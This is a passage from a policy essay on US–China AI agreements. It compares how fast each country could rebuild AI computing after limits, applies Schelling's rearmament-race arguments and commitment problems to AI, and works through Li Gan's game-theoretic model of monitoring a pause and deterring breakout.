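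The harder part would be packaging the dies and attaching memory to them, which TSMC does almost entirely in Taiwan. South Korea would also have to keep shipping HBM from a region at war. Insurance Journal puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62%, so there are other sources of these chips (the CNAS figure of 90% for TSMC presumably covers a narrower group). But few companies outside Taiwan have packaged large AI chips in volume. The packaging capacity that the United States had built outside Taiwan before the war would largely determine whether it could save 4% of its supply or only 1%, and that difference would decide which country rebuilt first.

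None of this would matter for years if the agreement had left the chips in place, because the United States already has far more chips than either target requires.

### After ten years of limits

A long agreement could change the result even without a war. This could happen if the agreement lasted into the mid-2030s, Huawei's suppliers could by then support 15 million H100-equivalents a year (the middle of Epoch's most favourable scenario for 2030), and American output had stayed at its 2026 level.

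China would then need about 8 months for the smaller target and 12 for the larger one, while the United States would still need 3.3 and 5.6. China would be five to six months behind instead of one to six years, and most of the remaining gap would come from SMIC's slow production cycle. If US output had instead grown to the nearly 100 million a year that Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028, the US time for the larger target would fall only to 3.6 months, because that target is just 5 million and the first batch takes three months regardless of output.

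A lack of electricity would probably not hold China back either. Rhodium estimates that by 2030 China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres, equivalent to about 110 gigawatts after adjusting for less efficient Chinese chips. Rhodium thinks this is ample to match total American computing.

Closing the fabs would be riskier for the United States after such a period than it is now. If China reopened its fabs a year earlier and then produced chips at the rate in this scenario, it would be first to reach any target below about 40 million H100-equivalents. At today's rates, the same head start would put it first only for targets below 900,000. This scenario strongly favours China, and Chinese chipmakers could easily fall short of it. But an American negotiator in 2026 would still have reason to worry about a clause that closes fabs for ten years.

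### Will the American lead last?

Analysts who expect a lasting American lead mostly base their case on chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) called total computing power the real American advantage, even as Chinese models caught up on benchmarks. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) expected weak manufacturing and software to put China at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade.

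In 2025, Chinese chips seemed to be catching up. The best one had about a third of the computing power of the best Western chip, up from about a tenth in 2018. That trend has since reversed. By September 2026, Epoch estimated that Nvidia's B300 had about seven times the computing power of Huawei's Ascend 950, and it expected the gap to reach 17.5 times by the following year. Some of the change comes from measuring the chips with a different number format, but the newer figures support the pessimists about China more than the 2025 trend did.

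The other side thinks chips are too narrow a measure. Rhodium sees the American lead in chips as the lead of a group of allies, so it wants a coalition. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also want a coalition, and they call the American lead in data centres fragile. They rank ten countries, excluding China, by the value of a new data centre, and a one-year delay to American projects drops the United States from second place to fifth.

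Harithas and Rhodium both think the long contest will come down to industrial strength, but Harithas expects that to hurt China because he thinks its improvised chip supply will fall short as models grow. They differ mainly about whether China will have built a full chip industry of its own by then. Foreign companies still dominate China's market for chipmaking equipment, but since mid-2024 the five largest foreign makers' sales there have fallen by about 3% a year, while the five largest Chinese makers' sales have grown by 36% a year. Naura, China's largest equipment company, makes nearly every type of chipmaking machine except lithography machines, which China needs most.

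People disagree even more about how long the race will last. In its December report, Rhodium Group describes a dispute in Washington over full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI models build their successors without human help. Anthropic and many who favour tight export controls think the United States has a limited window in which its computing lead could become decisive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others see self-improvement as another step in normal AI development, and think tight controls would only speed up Chinese self-reliance.

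If Anthropic is right, a race begun soon after an agreement would probably end while the American advantage in chips was still large. If Huang is right, rebuilding might take several years, long enough for China's factories and power stations to make a difference. Most of the analysts who disagree about the lead are assuming races of different lengths, so both groups could be right.

The other large uncertainty is whether allies would help the United States rebuild. By Rhodium's count, TSMC alone has more than 11 times as much capacity for chips finer than seven nanometres as Huawei and SMIC have at seven nanometres. With that capacity on the American side, China would need most of a decade to catch up even if its plans went well. If Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands stayed neutral, the United States would have its stored chips, its designs and a few fabs in Arizona, and it could well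 rebuild more slowly than China once the stored chips ran out.

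## In a crisis, which side is pressed to move first?

The government that rebuilds more slowly would usually be under more pressure to start first, because it loses any race that both begin on the same day. The faster one can normally wait for proof that the other has started. But if a lead of a few months would be decisive, the faster government also has a reason to start, because it would win.

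This section considers an open race to rebuild. After a quarrel over Taiwan, for example, both governments come to believe that the agreement may not last, and each watches the other for signs of rebuilding. Secret cheating in calm years raises separate monitoring problems.

### Schelling's race to rearm

Nuclear strategists studied this problem long before anyone proposed limits on AI. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, wrote about it in 1962 and again in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009). There he argued that every former nuclear power could rebuild after disarming, because the expertise and much of the equipment would survive. He compared such countries to Switzerland, which didn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. He thought that to judge a disarmed country's strength, one would need a schedule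 of how many weapons it could make by what date.

If a major war then looks likely, each government has to assume that the others will start rebuilding, so it starts too. Whoever finishes first has a short monopoly and a strong reason to use it. It could attack its rivals' plants while demanding surrender, or threaten to attack unless they stop work and admit its inspectors. Schelling pointed out that every government would regard such actions as self-defence. He expected "hair-trigger mobilization plans" in a dozen countries and thought every crisis would become a nuclear crisis.

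Schelling considered unequal rebuilding speed in his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026). If neither side had nuclear weapons, he wrote, "asymmetrical lead times in nuclear rearmament could be decisive", whether rebuilding took days or months. A government that expected to finish first would expect to dominate.

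The same book explains why precautions can start a race. In 1914, the European powers prepared for war by sending troops to the border by rail, which was also how they would begin one. Russia could have mobilised only against Austria to avoid alarming Germany, but it couldn't have expanded that into a full mobilisation, so it would have been exposed to a German attack. Similarly, a government that moved its AI chips out of storage as a precaution would be doing the same thing as a government trying to win the race.

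Herman Kahn, another Cold War strategist, worried more about the stronger side. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) quotes his 1960 warning that a country with a "greater ability to rearm" might feel obliged to stop the arms race before a balance of terror returned. The most reliable way to do that would be to stop its opponent.

The argument only partly applies to AI. A nuclear weapon can destroy a rival's plants on the day it is ready, while the first rebuilt AI model might not be able to stop a rival from finishing its own. The United States and China would also presumably keep their nuclear weapons under an AI agreement, so the winner of an AI race would still face a rival that could destroy its cities.

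*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage that very advanced AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals in most ways but would still fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could overcome those weapons too, for example by finding every missile submarine. Schelling's argument applies in full only if the winner could get a strategic monopoly, and nobody knows how long a lead that would take.

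### Would governments really race?

Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a reply to Schelling on the blog of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, argued that Schelling overrated what a handful of bombs could do. Nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but destroying cities has seldom won wars. In the American Civil War, Sherman burned Atlanta and the Union captured Richmond, yet the war ended only when the Confederate armies were surrounded. Bollfrass agreed that every government would have a plan to rearm, but argued that each would weigh the costs before using it. He found it "far from self-evident" that the urge to strike first would be irresistible.

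He also argued that the great powers would never have disarmed unless they already thought a few bombs would not be decisive and had settled their worst quarrels. *Is "Weaponless Deterrence" Possible?* (Ford 2010), a summary of a longer paper by Ford, describes the same idea as the possibility that the problem solves itself. This is a good reason to expect calm at the start, but a weaker reason to expect it ten years later, when there might be new leaders and new quarrels. A government that signed an AI agreement because it feared losing control of the technology might well be followed by one that mainly feared China, or the United States.

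Another reply is that racing is pointless if everyone can rebuild equally well. This idea goes back to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan for putting nuclear energy under an international authority. The authority couldn't have defended its plants against the countries where they stood, so the plan was to spread them among the main powers. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs and be at no disadvantage. In 1984 the writer and disarmament campaigner Jonathan Schell extended the idea to a world without nuclear weapons, in which "factory would deter factory".

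But the idea only works if the factories are about equally good. The 1946 report itself raised the concern that other countries wouldn't feel safe while the important plants were all in the United States. Michael Mazarr, who defended plans like Schell's in the 1990s, saw the same difficulty and, Ford reports, wanted to make sure no state could gain enormous leverage by "sprinting out of the reconstitution starting gates". AI chip production is very unevenly spread, so if the United States could count on its allies' factories, Chinese factories wouldn't deter it very well.

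Kenneth Waltz, an international relations theorist, rejected Schell's idea even for evenly matched countries. He thought only finished weapons deter, so one country's factories can't deter another from producing weapons. Mazarr replied that no government would adopt a doctrine of firing weapons as soon as it had reassembled them. Ford doubted that a doctrine would restrain a government that saw a chance to end the contest.

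All these arguments assume that leaders calculate well under pressure. Reppy and Kelleher (2017), in *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, note that research in psychology has discredited this assumption. Their point weakens Bollfrass's argument, which assumes careful governments, as much as Schelling's, which assumes nervous ones. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay, argues that Schelling and his colleagues based their ideas about arms races and surprise attacks on a simplistic reading of the past. The events of 1914 show that mobilisation can trap governments, but not how often it does.

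### What a head start is worth

Suppose again that the faster side needs 6 months to rebuild and the slower side 10. If both start on the same day, the faster side finishes four months ahead, so the slower side finishes first only if it starts more than four months earlier.

But finishing first may not matter much if the lead is too short to be decisive. The table shows how long each side can wait to start rebuilding after the other starts, depending on how long a lead must be to be decisive.

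| Shortest decisive lead | Lead if both start together | Slower side must start within | Faster side must start within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months, decisive | Too late even on the same day | 6 months |
| 4 months | 4 months, just decisive | The same day | 8 months |
| 8 months | 4 months, not decisive | 4 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 4 months, not decisive | 8 months | 16 months |

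The faster side always has eight months longer to respond than the slower side. It can wait almost four months and still finish first, or longer if it is willing to finish slightly behind. So a rumour, or a few trucks leaving a chip warehouse, gives it no good reason to start rebuilding, and it can ask questions and wait for proof.

The slower side can wait for proof that the other has started rebuilding only if a lead must be long to be decisive. If a four-month lead would be decisive, the slower side has to start on the same day as the faster side. Since it can't be sure of detecting the other's start that quickly, it has to start on suspicion, and starting early gives the faster side the proof it was waiting for.

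The table assumes that the leader does nothing to hold back the other side. If the slower side finished after 10 months and used its new AI to disrupt its rival's work, the faster side couldn't safely wait the 12 or 16 months in the last two rows.

The rough estimates for the United States and China give much larger gaps than four months. If both had destroyed their chips but kept their fabs, China would have to start about a year early to win a race to 500,000 H100-equivalents, and almost six years early to win one to 5 million. The United States would almost certainly notice an open effort of that length.

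If one side can rebuild much faster than the other, starting early is pointless for the slower side. Its government may look for another way to avoid losing.

Schelling's race is most plausible when the two sides are nearly equal. After an agreement that only halted training, both countries would have far more chips than they needed for the smaller target, and a few weeks' head start could decide which finished first. If a short lead were also decisive, both would be in what Schelling's *Arms and Influence* treats as the worst situation, in which each side thinks it can win if it is quick and will lose if it is slow.

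### Fear and opportunity

A government might start rebuilding because it fears the other is about to, or because it expects to win even if the other isn't rebuilding. Strategists have mostly studied the first motive. Reppy and Kelleher quote the nuclear analyst James Acton, who calls a situation stable when neither government is tempted to fire its nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. An AI agreement could be stable in this sense and still collapse because one government saw a chance to win.

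In the simple example, fear mainly affects the slower side and opportunity mainly affects the faster side. Fear grows when a short lead would be decisive, when ordinary precautions look like rebuilding, and when governments don't know which of them is faster. This uncertainty would probably grow with time. Ford thinks dictatorships would find it easier than democracies to keep an idle industry ready, so the American government might discover in a crisis that it had misjudged how fast each country could rebuild.

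Opportunity gives the faster side a stronger reason to move first if the lead it expects would be decisive, which is most likely if AIs take over AI research and improve very quickly. The reason is also stronger if that side signed mainly to hold back its rival. Peter Wilson, a defence analyst whom Ford cites, pointed to one restraint when he asked which American president would restart weapons production, except in the face of an extraordinary threat, if that would set off nuclear programmes around the world. Rebuilding AI could likewise bring in third countries that had stayed out while the two largest powers kept their limits.

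The United States would have its own reason to let China move first, because the allies it relies on for chips would be more willing to help if China had broken out of the agreement. In the example, the allies might deliver at once if the slower side started the race but hesitate for five months if the faster side did. A faster side that started first would then need 11 months instead of 6. It would lose to a slower rival that started on the same day, so it would do better to wait.

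A crisis over Taiwan would reverse this advice. The American advantage depends on chip deliveries from Taiwan, so a president who expected a blockade within weeks would want to get as many chips as possible off the island first, for fear that the United States would become the slower side. That would look like the start of a race, and the Chinese government might then bring forward whatever it was planning.

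Psychology gives some reason to think that fear of falling behind is the stronger motive. Reppy and Kelleher mention loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, among the biases that deterrence models leave out. If loss aversion affects governments as it affects individuals, a government about to fall behind would take risks that one about to pull ahead would not. It is uncertain how far it affects governments.

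### Why a promise would be hard to believe

Both governments would probably prefer a deal to an unrestrained race. The faster side could promise not to exploit its lead, and the slower side could promise not to start early. But the faster side would have to keep its promise after the balance of power had shifted in its favor, when it would face weaker consequences for breaking it.

James Fearon argued in 1995 that a state gaining power can't bind itself not to use that power later, and that this can lead to war even between governments that would both be better off with a settlement. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

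Suppose two governments are in dispute over something worth 100 to each. The faster side can hand over 20 of it now, and the two will divide the other 80 after the faster side has rebuilt. If the slower side forces a showdown now, each side has an even chance of getting everything and loses 10 in the fight, so each can expect 40.

Suppose waiting cuts the slower side's chance of winning a later fight to 10%. It would then gain 8 on average from a fight over the remaining 80 but lose 10 by fighting. Its rival knows this, so the slower side would have to settle for almost none of the 80. If it waits, the most it can count on is the 20 it gets today, which is less than the 40 it expects from fighting now. So it fights now, even though an even split without a fight would have given each side 50. The faster side would promise that split, but once it was ahead it would have no reason to keep the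 promise.

The result depends on how much rebuilding shifts the odds. If it only reduced the slower side's chance from 50% to 40%, a later fight would be worth 22 to that side. Adding the 20 it got today makes 42, so it would do slightly better to wait. Robert Powell made the general point in 2006 that bargaining breaks down when power shifts quickly and by a large amount compared with what a deal can transfer in the meantime.

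For AI, this means the length of a lead matters less than how much it would change the odds in a dispute. A four-month lead in ordinary commercial AI would change those odds very little, and the two governments could bargain around it, but the same lead at the start of runaway AI progress might change them completely. In that case, the slower government's best chance to act would come just before the race began, and a promise from its rival would do little to change that.

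In 1989, James Morrow applied similar reasoning to arms races. When rivals arm at unequal speeds, one can gain a temporary advantage that it has reason to use before the other catches up. This applies to a slower rebuilder that starts early. In the example, a seven-month head start would let it finish three months ahead of its rival. If a three-month lead isn't decisive, its government would have to use the lead before it disappeared.

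### What the slower side could do instead

The slower government could seek a settlement. Schelling suggested that rivals in a crisis might, "just might", agree to rebuild together up to small arsenals, under the same inspectors who had checked their disarmament. In a similar AI deal, both countries would return to an agreed level of computing at the same pace. The slower side would gain most because it would no longer fall behind. The faster side would give up a potential lead, so it would accept only if it thought that lead would not be decisive or that its rival might do something desperate.

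Joint rebuilding also partly solves the commitment problem. Neither government has to trust a promise about the distant future, because each can watch the other's progress month by month and stop if it sees cheating. But the governments would have to negotiate the levels very quickly, while each suspected the other of using the talks to gain time. They would have a better chance if they had worked out the plan years before.

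It could also start early, which would give it a chance of winning and, if the start were visible, might frighten the rival into concessions. Schelling recommended tactics of this kind despite his warnings about races. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes a memo he sent to President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961. He advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should use them to show resolve, with the destruction of targets only incidental.

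Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, saw that if the Americans used three nuclear weapons as a signal, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until one side launched a full first strike. A slower rebuilder that restarted a few data centres as a signal would be in a worse position, because its rival could answer each step with a bigger one, and do so more easily.

The most dangerous choice is to try to stop the rival's rebuilding. Hendrycks and colleagues note that leaders have considered similar moves before. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Japan did attack in 1941, when it faced an American fleet it could not hope to match. So governments are tempted to attack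 while they still have the chance, but they aren't forced to.

### Threats of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to turn this danger into a source of stability. In what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so none tries. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. They think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage and that the great powers are already in this situation. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell each other how they would escalate, make data centres more transparent, and build them far from cities.

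Critics argue that governments may not be able to tell when an ordinary AI project has become a bid for dominance, so they might act too late or attack something harmless. They also find a threat to attack a nuclear power's industry hard to believe, because the victim might hit back much harder. Sabotage may only delay a project, and the victim would learn to protect the next one. The prospect of losing a few months of work is also a weaker deterrent than nuclear retaliation, which would be a catastrophe.

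An agreement might make the threat somewhat clearer. Without one, nobody has defined which data centres are too big, whereas a treaty limit would give both governments a size to monitor. But if both sides had the right to withdraw, as most treaties allow, each would have to decide whether the other's announced rebuild was an aggressive move or a legal precaution.

The threat of sabotage would matter most when the two sides rebuild at different speeds. In the example, a setback of more than four months would make the faster side the slower one. A government that couldn't build faster might therefore spend money on ways to slow its rival. China could not make 23 million H100-equivalents a year, but it might be able to disrupt the supply chains of the companies that do. The faster side could also use sabotage, so the contest wouldn't necessarily favour the slower side, but it would make rebuilding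 speed a less reliable guide to who would win.

The value of being able to rebuild depends on how exposed each side's plants are. Ford calls any target whose loss would halt rebuilding a "showstopper". An enemy can stop a finished missile on a submarine only by destroying the missile or the submarine, and both are hard to find. If the missile has yet to be built, the enemy needs to break only one link in its production, such as a laboratory, a storage site or an assembly plant. AI chips also depend on many links. Most of those for American chips are in Taiwan and South Korea, and one interruption could idle the rest. More of the links for Huawei's chips are on Chinese territory.

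The usual remedy is to spread out the plants and build spares. Ford observed that the United States had done the opposite with its nuclear weapons industry since the Cold War, closing sites to save money. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz suggested burying the most important facilities, but Ford doubted that this would be enough, since the whole chain has to survive and keep working together. These measures would be harder still for AI, because no company would choose to put a fab underground, and duplicate fabs cost billions of dollars each and take years to build.

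An attacker would need to hit fewer targets under a deeper agreement. If the agreement only halted training, a country's chips would still be running in many data centres, and losing one centre would delay the country only a little. If the chips were in storage, they would probably sit at fewer sites. If they had been destroyed, the country would depend on a handful of fabs to replace them.

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling's advice for a crisis was "When in doubt, wait." He thought both sides could safely wait only if neither had to move first to save its own forces. If the side that rebuilds faster had plants that could survive an attack, it could let the slower side move first. If its plants were exposed, it would have to start rebuilding before it lost them, and would be under nearly as much pressure to move first as its rival.

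## Does unequal strength make secret cheating more tempting?

Unequal strength usually makes secret cheating more tempting for the weaker side. The weaker side would gain as much from a successful breakout as the stronger side would, but it gains less from keeping the agreement. However, it also takes longer to turn a secret start into a lead, which gives its rival more time to respond. The agreement's terms can make the stronger side the more tempted one, because they affect how much each side gains by complying.

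In an open race, both governments know that the agreement is over. A government that cheats in secret is betting that it can get far enough ahead before its rival notices. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out when that bet is worth making. Gan models a pause between a leader and a follower whose AI is six months behind. During the pause, both governments stop training better models but keep doing safety research and installing chips.

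### The four payoffs

Each government chooses whether to keep the pause or to advance in secret. That gives four possible outcomes for each of them, and Gan puts a value on each. (The letters stand for values here, not for months as in the earlier formulas.)

| Outcome for one government | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 2.5 | 90% × 3 − 0.2 |
| It breaks out and its rival doesn't answer (T) | 3.2 | 80% × 5 − 0.8 |
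| Both race (R) | 1.0 | 60% × 3 − 0.8 |
| It waits while its rival advances (S) | 0.6 | 80% × 1 − 0.2 |

Survival is worth 1, and strategic control, roughly the position of dominant power, is worth another 4. If both governments pause or both race, they split control equally, so each has 3 at stake. If one breaks out while the other waits, the first gets all the control and has 5 at stake, and the other has only its survival, worth 1. The percentages are the chances of avoiding an AI catastrophe, which are highest when neither government advances. The last number is the cost, 0.8 for developing AI and 0.2 for pausing.

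Without monitoring, each government does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If its rival pauses, it gets 3.2 instead of 2.5, and if its rival advances, it gets 1.0 instead of 0.6. So both advance and get 1.0, although both would have preferred a mutual pause.

The temptation to cheat depends on how much control is worth. An online review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, raises the question of whether the race is winner-takes-all or whether finishing third would just mean being billionaires in a world of trillionaires. In Gan's formulas, if control were worth less than 2 rather than 4, even a successful breakout would be worth less than cooperating, so neither government would need to be monitored.

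### How much monitoring is enough

Monitoring makes a breakout riskier. Suppose inspectors uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month, and the other government can still respond if it learns of the programme within a window of w months. The chance that it finds out in time is 1 − e^(−mw). If it does, it restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets the race value R instead of the breakout value T. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

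m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln((T − R) / (C − R))

ξ (xi) measures the temptation to cheat. It is the natural log of a fraction whose top is what a cheater gains if nobody catches it in time and whose bottom is what a government gains from cooperating, both compared with a race. With the values in the table, ξ is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or about 0.38.

A response window of 12 months requires 0.032 findings a month, or about one every 31 months. At that rate, inspectors would catch a cheater in time only 32% of the time. A cheater would then have a 32% chance of getting 1.0 and a 68% chance of getting 3.2, for an average of 2.5, the same as cooperating.

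Gan points out that a breakout at this level of monitoring would still succeed about two times in three. Few governments would feel safe with those odds. Keeping the chance of a successful breakout below 10% would take about six times as much monitoring.

Both governments also have to be willing to pay for monitoring. It costs each of them 27m in the baseline, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 0.056. That is just enough to deter a breakout when the response window is 6.9 months. With a shorter window, deterrence would cost more than the agreement is worth. Even with a 12-month window, meeting the 10% standard would cost more than three times what either government would pay.

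The threat to restart must also be believable. In this model, it is, because racing is worth 1.0 to the complying government and continuing to wait is worth 0.6. Mutual racing also remains a stable outcome, so the model shows when a pause could hold but doesn't establish that it would.

### What the follower learns from the leader

The response window depends on how quickly the follower can catch up with a leader that has stopped. In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done. One form of diffusion is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Chinese companies have depended heavily on distillation, according to *AI breakout time* (2026), an online essay about enforcing a pause. That may help explain why Chinese models are only months behind despite the large American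 lead in computing.

In Gan's baseline, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap every month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. The 81% follows from two assumptions Gan borrowed from the AI Futures Project, not from measurement. The assumptions are that the follower is about six months behind and that it would need about 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped.

Catching up can take twice as long as the lead because diffusion fades as the gap closes. Suppose a follower is six steps behind and moves one step a month, with 0.8 of each step coming from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower covers about four steps in the first six months. By then it has little left to learn from the leader, and the last two steps take another six months. For a follower whose own research runs at a constant speed, the general formula is

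catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. Here u is 4 and δ is 0.8 / 6, which gives about 12 months.

Better security could therefore lengthen the window. If the leader halved diffusion and the follower's own research stayed the same, the catch-up time would rise from 12 to 14.9 months.

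### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Computing power doubles every six months during Gan's pause. Doubling the pace of research takes four times the computing power, so both countries' potential research pace doubles every year. A follower that breaks out two years into the pause has to cover the same distance as one that breaks out on the first day, but it can move much faster.

| Month of the pause | Leader's response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of cooperating after paying for it |
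|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both governments would rather race than pay for the monitoring. In the baseline, the pause can hold only until month 18.9, when the window reaches the critical 6.9 months. The gap between the two countries' best models stays the same throughout, so a government that compared only the models would see no warning.

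How long the pause could hold depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could hold until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the pause couldn't hold even at the start. A two-month delay in restarting would shorten the pause to 10.9 months, and so would computing that doubles every three months instead of six. The pause in the AI Futures Project's plan would last five years, or 60 months.

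*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It starts from the AI Futures Project's figures, in which total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes runaway AI progress about five times faster. If that progress would have taken a year without the deal, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A government that fears a rival could win in a week has a strong reason to go first. Forethought would prefer to stop chip growth and let software improve slowly. In Gan's model, too, holding research capacity constant would keep the window from shrinking.

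*AI breakout time* proposes defining the pause by the length of this window. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year from a bomb. For AI, the essay recommends aiming for two to three years, so that the actual window is probably at least one year. If the window shrank, the authorities could lower the permitted level of AI, even by destroying the weights of the best models. Gan's baseline pause would not meet this standard on its first day.

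### A weaker follower takes longer

In Gan's baseline, the follower on its own does only as much research as the leader could do with 1.7% of its own computing. Gan then makes the follower stronger while keeping it six months behind.

| The follower | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 81% of its progress comes from diffusion (baseline) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
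| 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| No diffusion, half the leader's computing | 6.0 | Never |
| No diffusion, the same computing as the leader | 4.4 | Never |

Deterring a follower with as much computing as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the weaker follower. Considering timing alone, unequal strength therefore makes cheating by the follower easier to deter.

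China falls between these extremes, with about a seventh of American computing power, well above 1.7%. Putting a seventh into Gan's formula for a follower with no diffusion gives a catch-up time of about 10 months and a pause that could hold until about month 8. Diffusion would shorten both periods.

If the two countries had equally good models, a cheater would be ahead from the first day. Gan calculates that if a decisive lead required six months of progress at full speed, no pause could hold at the baseline monitoring cost. If it required 12 months of progress, the pause could hold until month 12.4.

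An agreement can push the countries toward this harder case. According to Forethought, the plan would cut the American share of the world's computing from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while raising China's from 8% to 20%. Companies would also publish their algorithms. The American lead in computing would shrink from ten to one to less than two to one, and the United States would lose much of its time to respond.

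### A weaker follower also has less to lose

In Gan's baseline, each side gets half of the control in a race. If the leader would get 55% instead, the follower's temptation rises from 0.38 to 0.48, and the last date for the pause moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60%, the temptation is 0.57 and the last date is month 2.9. The temptation rises because a smaller share makes both the pause and the race worth less to the follower, while a successful breakout is still worth 3.2.

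So being weaker gives the follower a slower start but a stronger motive to cheat. Gan's model varies these separately and doesn't link them, so it can't show which effect would be larger as a real gap widened.

The leader might also cheat. The baseline assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader, but the leader's computing power also grows during the pause. If the leader needed 12 months' worth of full-speed progress for a decisive breakout, the follower's time to respond would fall to 7 months after one year and to under 4 months after two. The leader's temptation to cheat would then determine when the pause failed, moving the failure from month 18.9 to month 12.4. The failure would stay at month 18.9 only if the leader needed at least 15.5 months' worth of progress.

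### The terms decide who is tempted

Gan gives each side the same share of control under the agreement as it would win in a race. Negotiators could agree on something else, such as letting the stronger side keep its advantage or dividing computing and its benefits equally.

This calculation isn't in Gan's paper. It uses the same payoffs but separates the two shares. Suppose the stronger side would win 60% of control in a race and the weaker side 40%. Racing is worth 1.24 to the stronger side and 0.76 to the weaker, and a successful breakout is worth 3.2 to either. If the agreement keeps the 60/40 split, cooperating is worth 2.86 to the stronger side and 2.14 to the weaker. If it divides control equally, cooperating is worth 2.5 to both.

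| | Agreement keeps 60/40 | Agreement divides control equally |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side's temptation (ξ) | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Weaker side's temptation (ξ) | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Most monitoring both would pay for | 0.051 | 0.047 |
| Monitoring needed if the weaker side's cheating is harder to answer | 0.066 | 0.039 |
| Monitoring needed if the stronger side's cheating is harder to answer | 0.036 | 0.055 |

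Under the 60/40 agreement, the weaker side's temptation to cheat is three times the stronger side's. Under the equal agreement, the stronger side is more tempted, because it has given up an advantage it could win back by racing. The two sides are equally tempted at a split of about 52 to 48.

The last two rows show that neither arrangement is always better. The first uses Gan's windows after a year of the pause, which leave 8.6 months to answer a breakout by the weaker side and 12 months to answer one by the stronger side. Equal division works in this case, but the 60/40 agreement needs more monitoring than the two sides would pay for. The second uses the earlier example, with rebuilding times of 6 and 10 months and a decisive lead of 12 months. If the faster rebuilder is also the stronger side, it has 16 months to answer a breakout and its rival has 8. The 60/40 agreement then works and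 equal division fails.

A generous deal for the weaker side can therefore backfire if the stronger side could rebuild quickly. The numbers are illustrative, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on their exact size. A negotiator would want the larger reward for compliance to go to the side whose cheating is harder to counter in time.

A very lopsided race also weakens deterrence. With Gan's payoffs, a government would restart rather than wait only if it expected more than a third of control in a race. If it expected less, it would rather watch its rival pull ahead than join a dangerous race it would probably lose. The stronger side would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating. Chinese leaders who looked at today's chip output might well expect less than a third.

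### What the model assumes

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and writes that the values assigned to survival and control are not based on evidence. The dates are therefore useful for comparing cases but not as forecasts.

Whether the pause holds depends most on the assumed risks. The game assumes a 60% chance of surviving a race, but in the paper's own simulation racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3% for a 36-month pause. When Gan puts the simulation's risks into the game, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breakout, so its threat to restart isn't believable. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the threat to work, and the pause can hold from then until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat works from the start, but cooperating is worth less, so the pause holds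 for only a few days. Governments have to fear AI enough to sign but not so much that they would refuse to restart, and the range of risk that meets both conditions could be narrow.

Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day passes the leader's frozen models during the leader's full 36-month pause. After overtaking the leader, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. The leader therefore still becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, after it restarts. Breaking out helps this follower only if it can use its temporary lead, for example to cripple the leader's programme.

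Gan's model is also a limited guide to the United States and China, because its leader has better AI models but isn't necessarily the faster rebuilder. The model covers only the shallowest kind of agreement, in which all chips stay in place and their number keeps growing, so it doesn't include the speed of each country's factories.

Gan's model assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms and that monitoring costs only money. Governments might object more to what inspectors would learn about their data centres than to the expense. Gan also solves for one round of decisions at a time, but two governments that expected to renew an agreement repeatedly might find it easier to keep.

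### Safety research as a remedy

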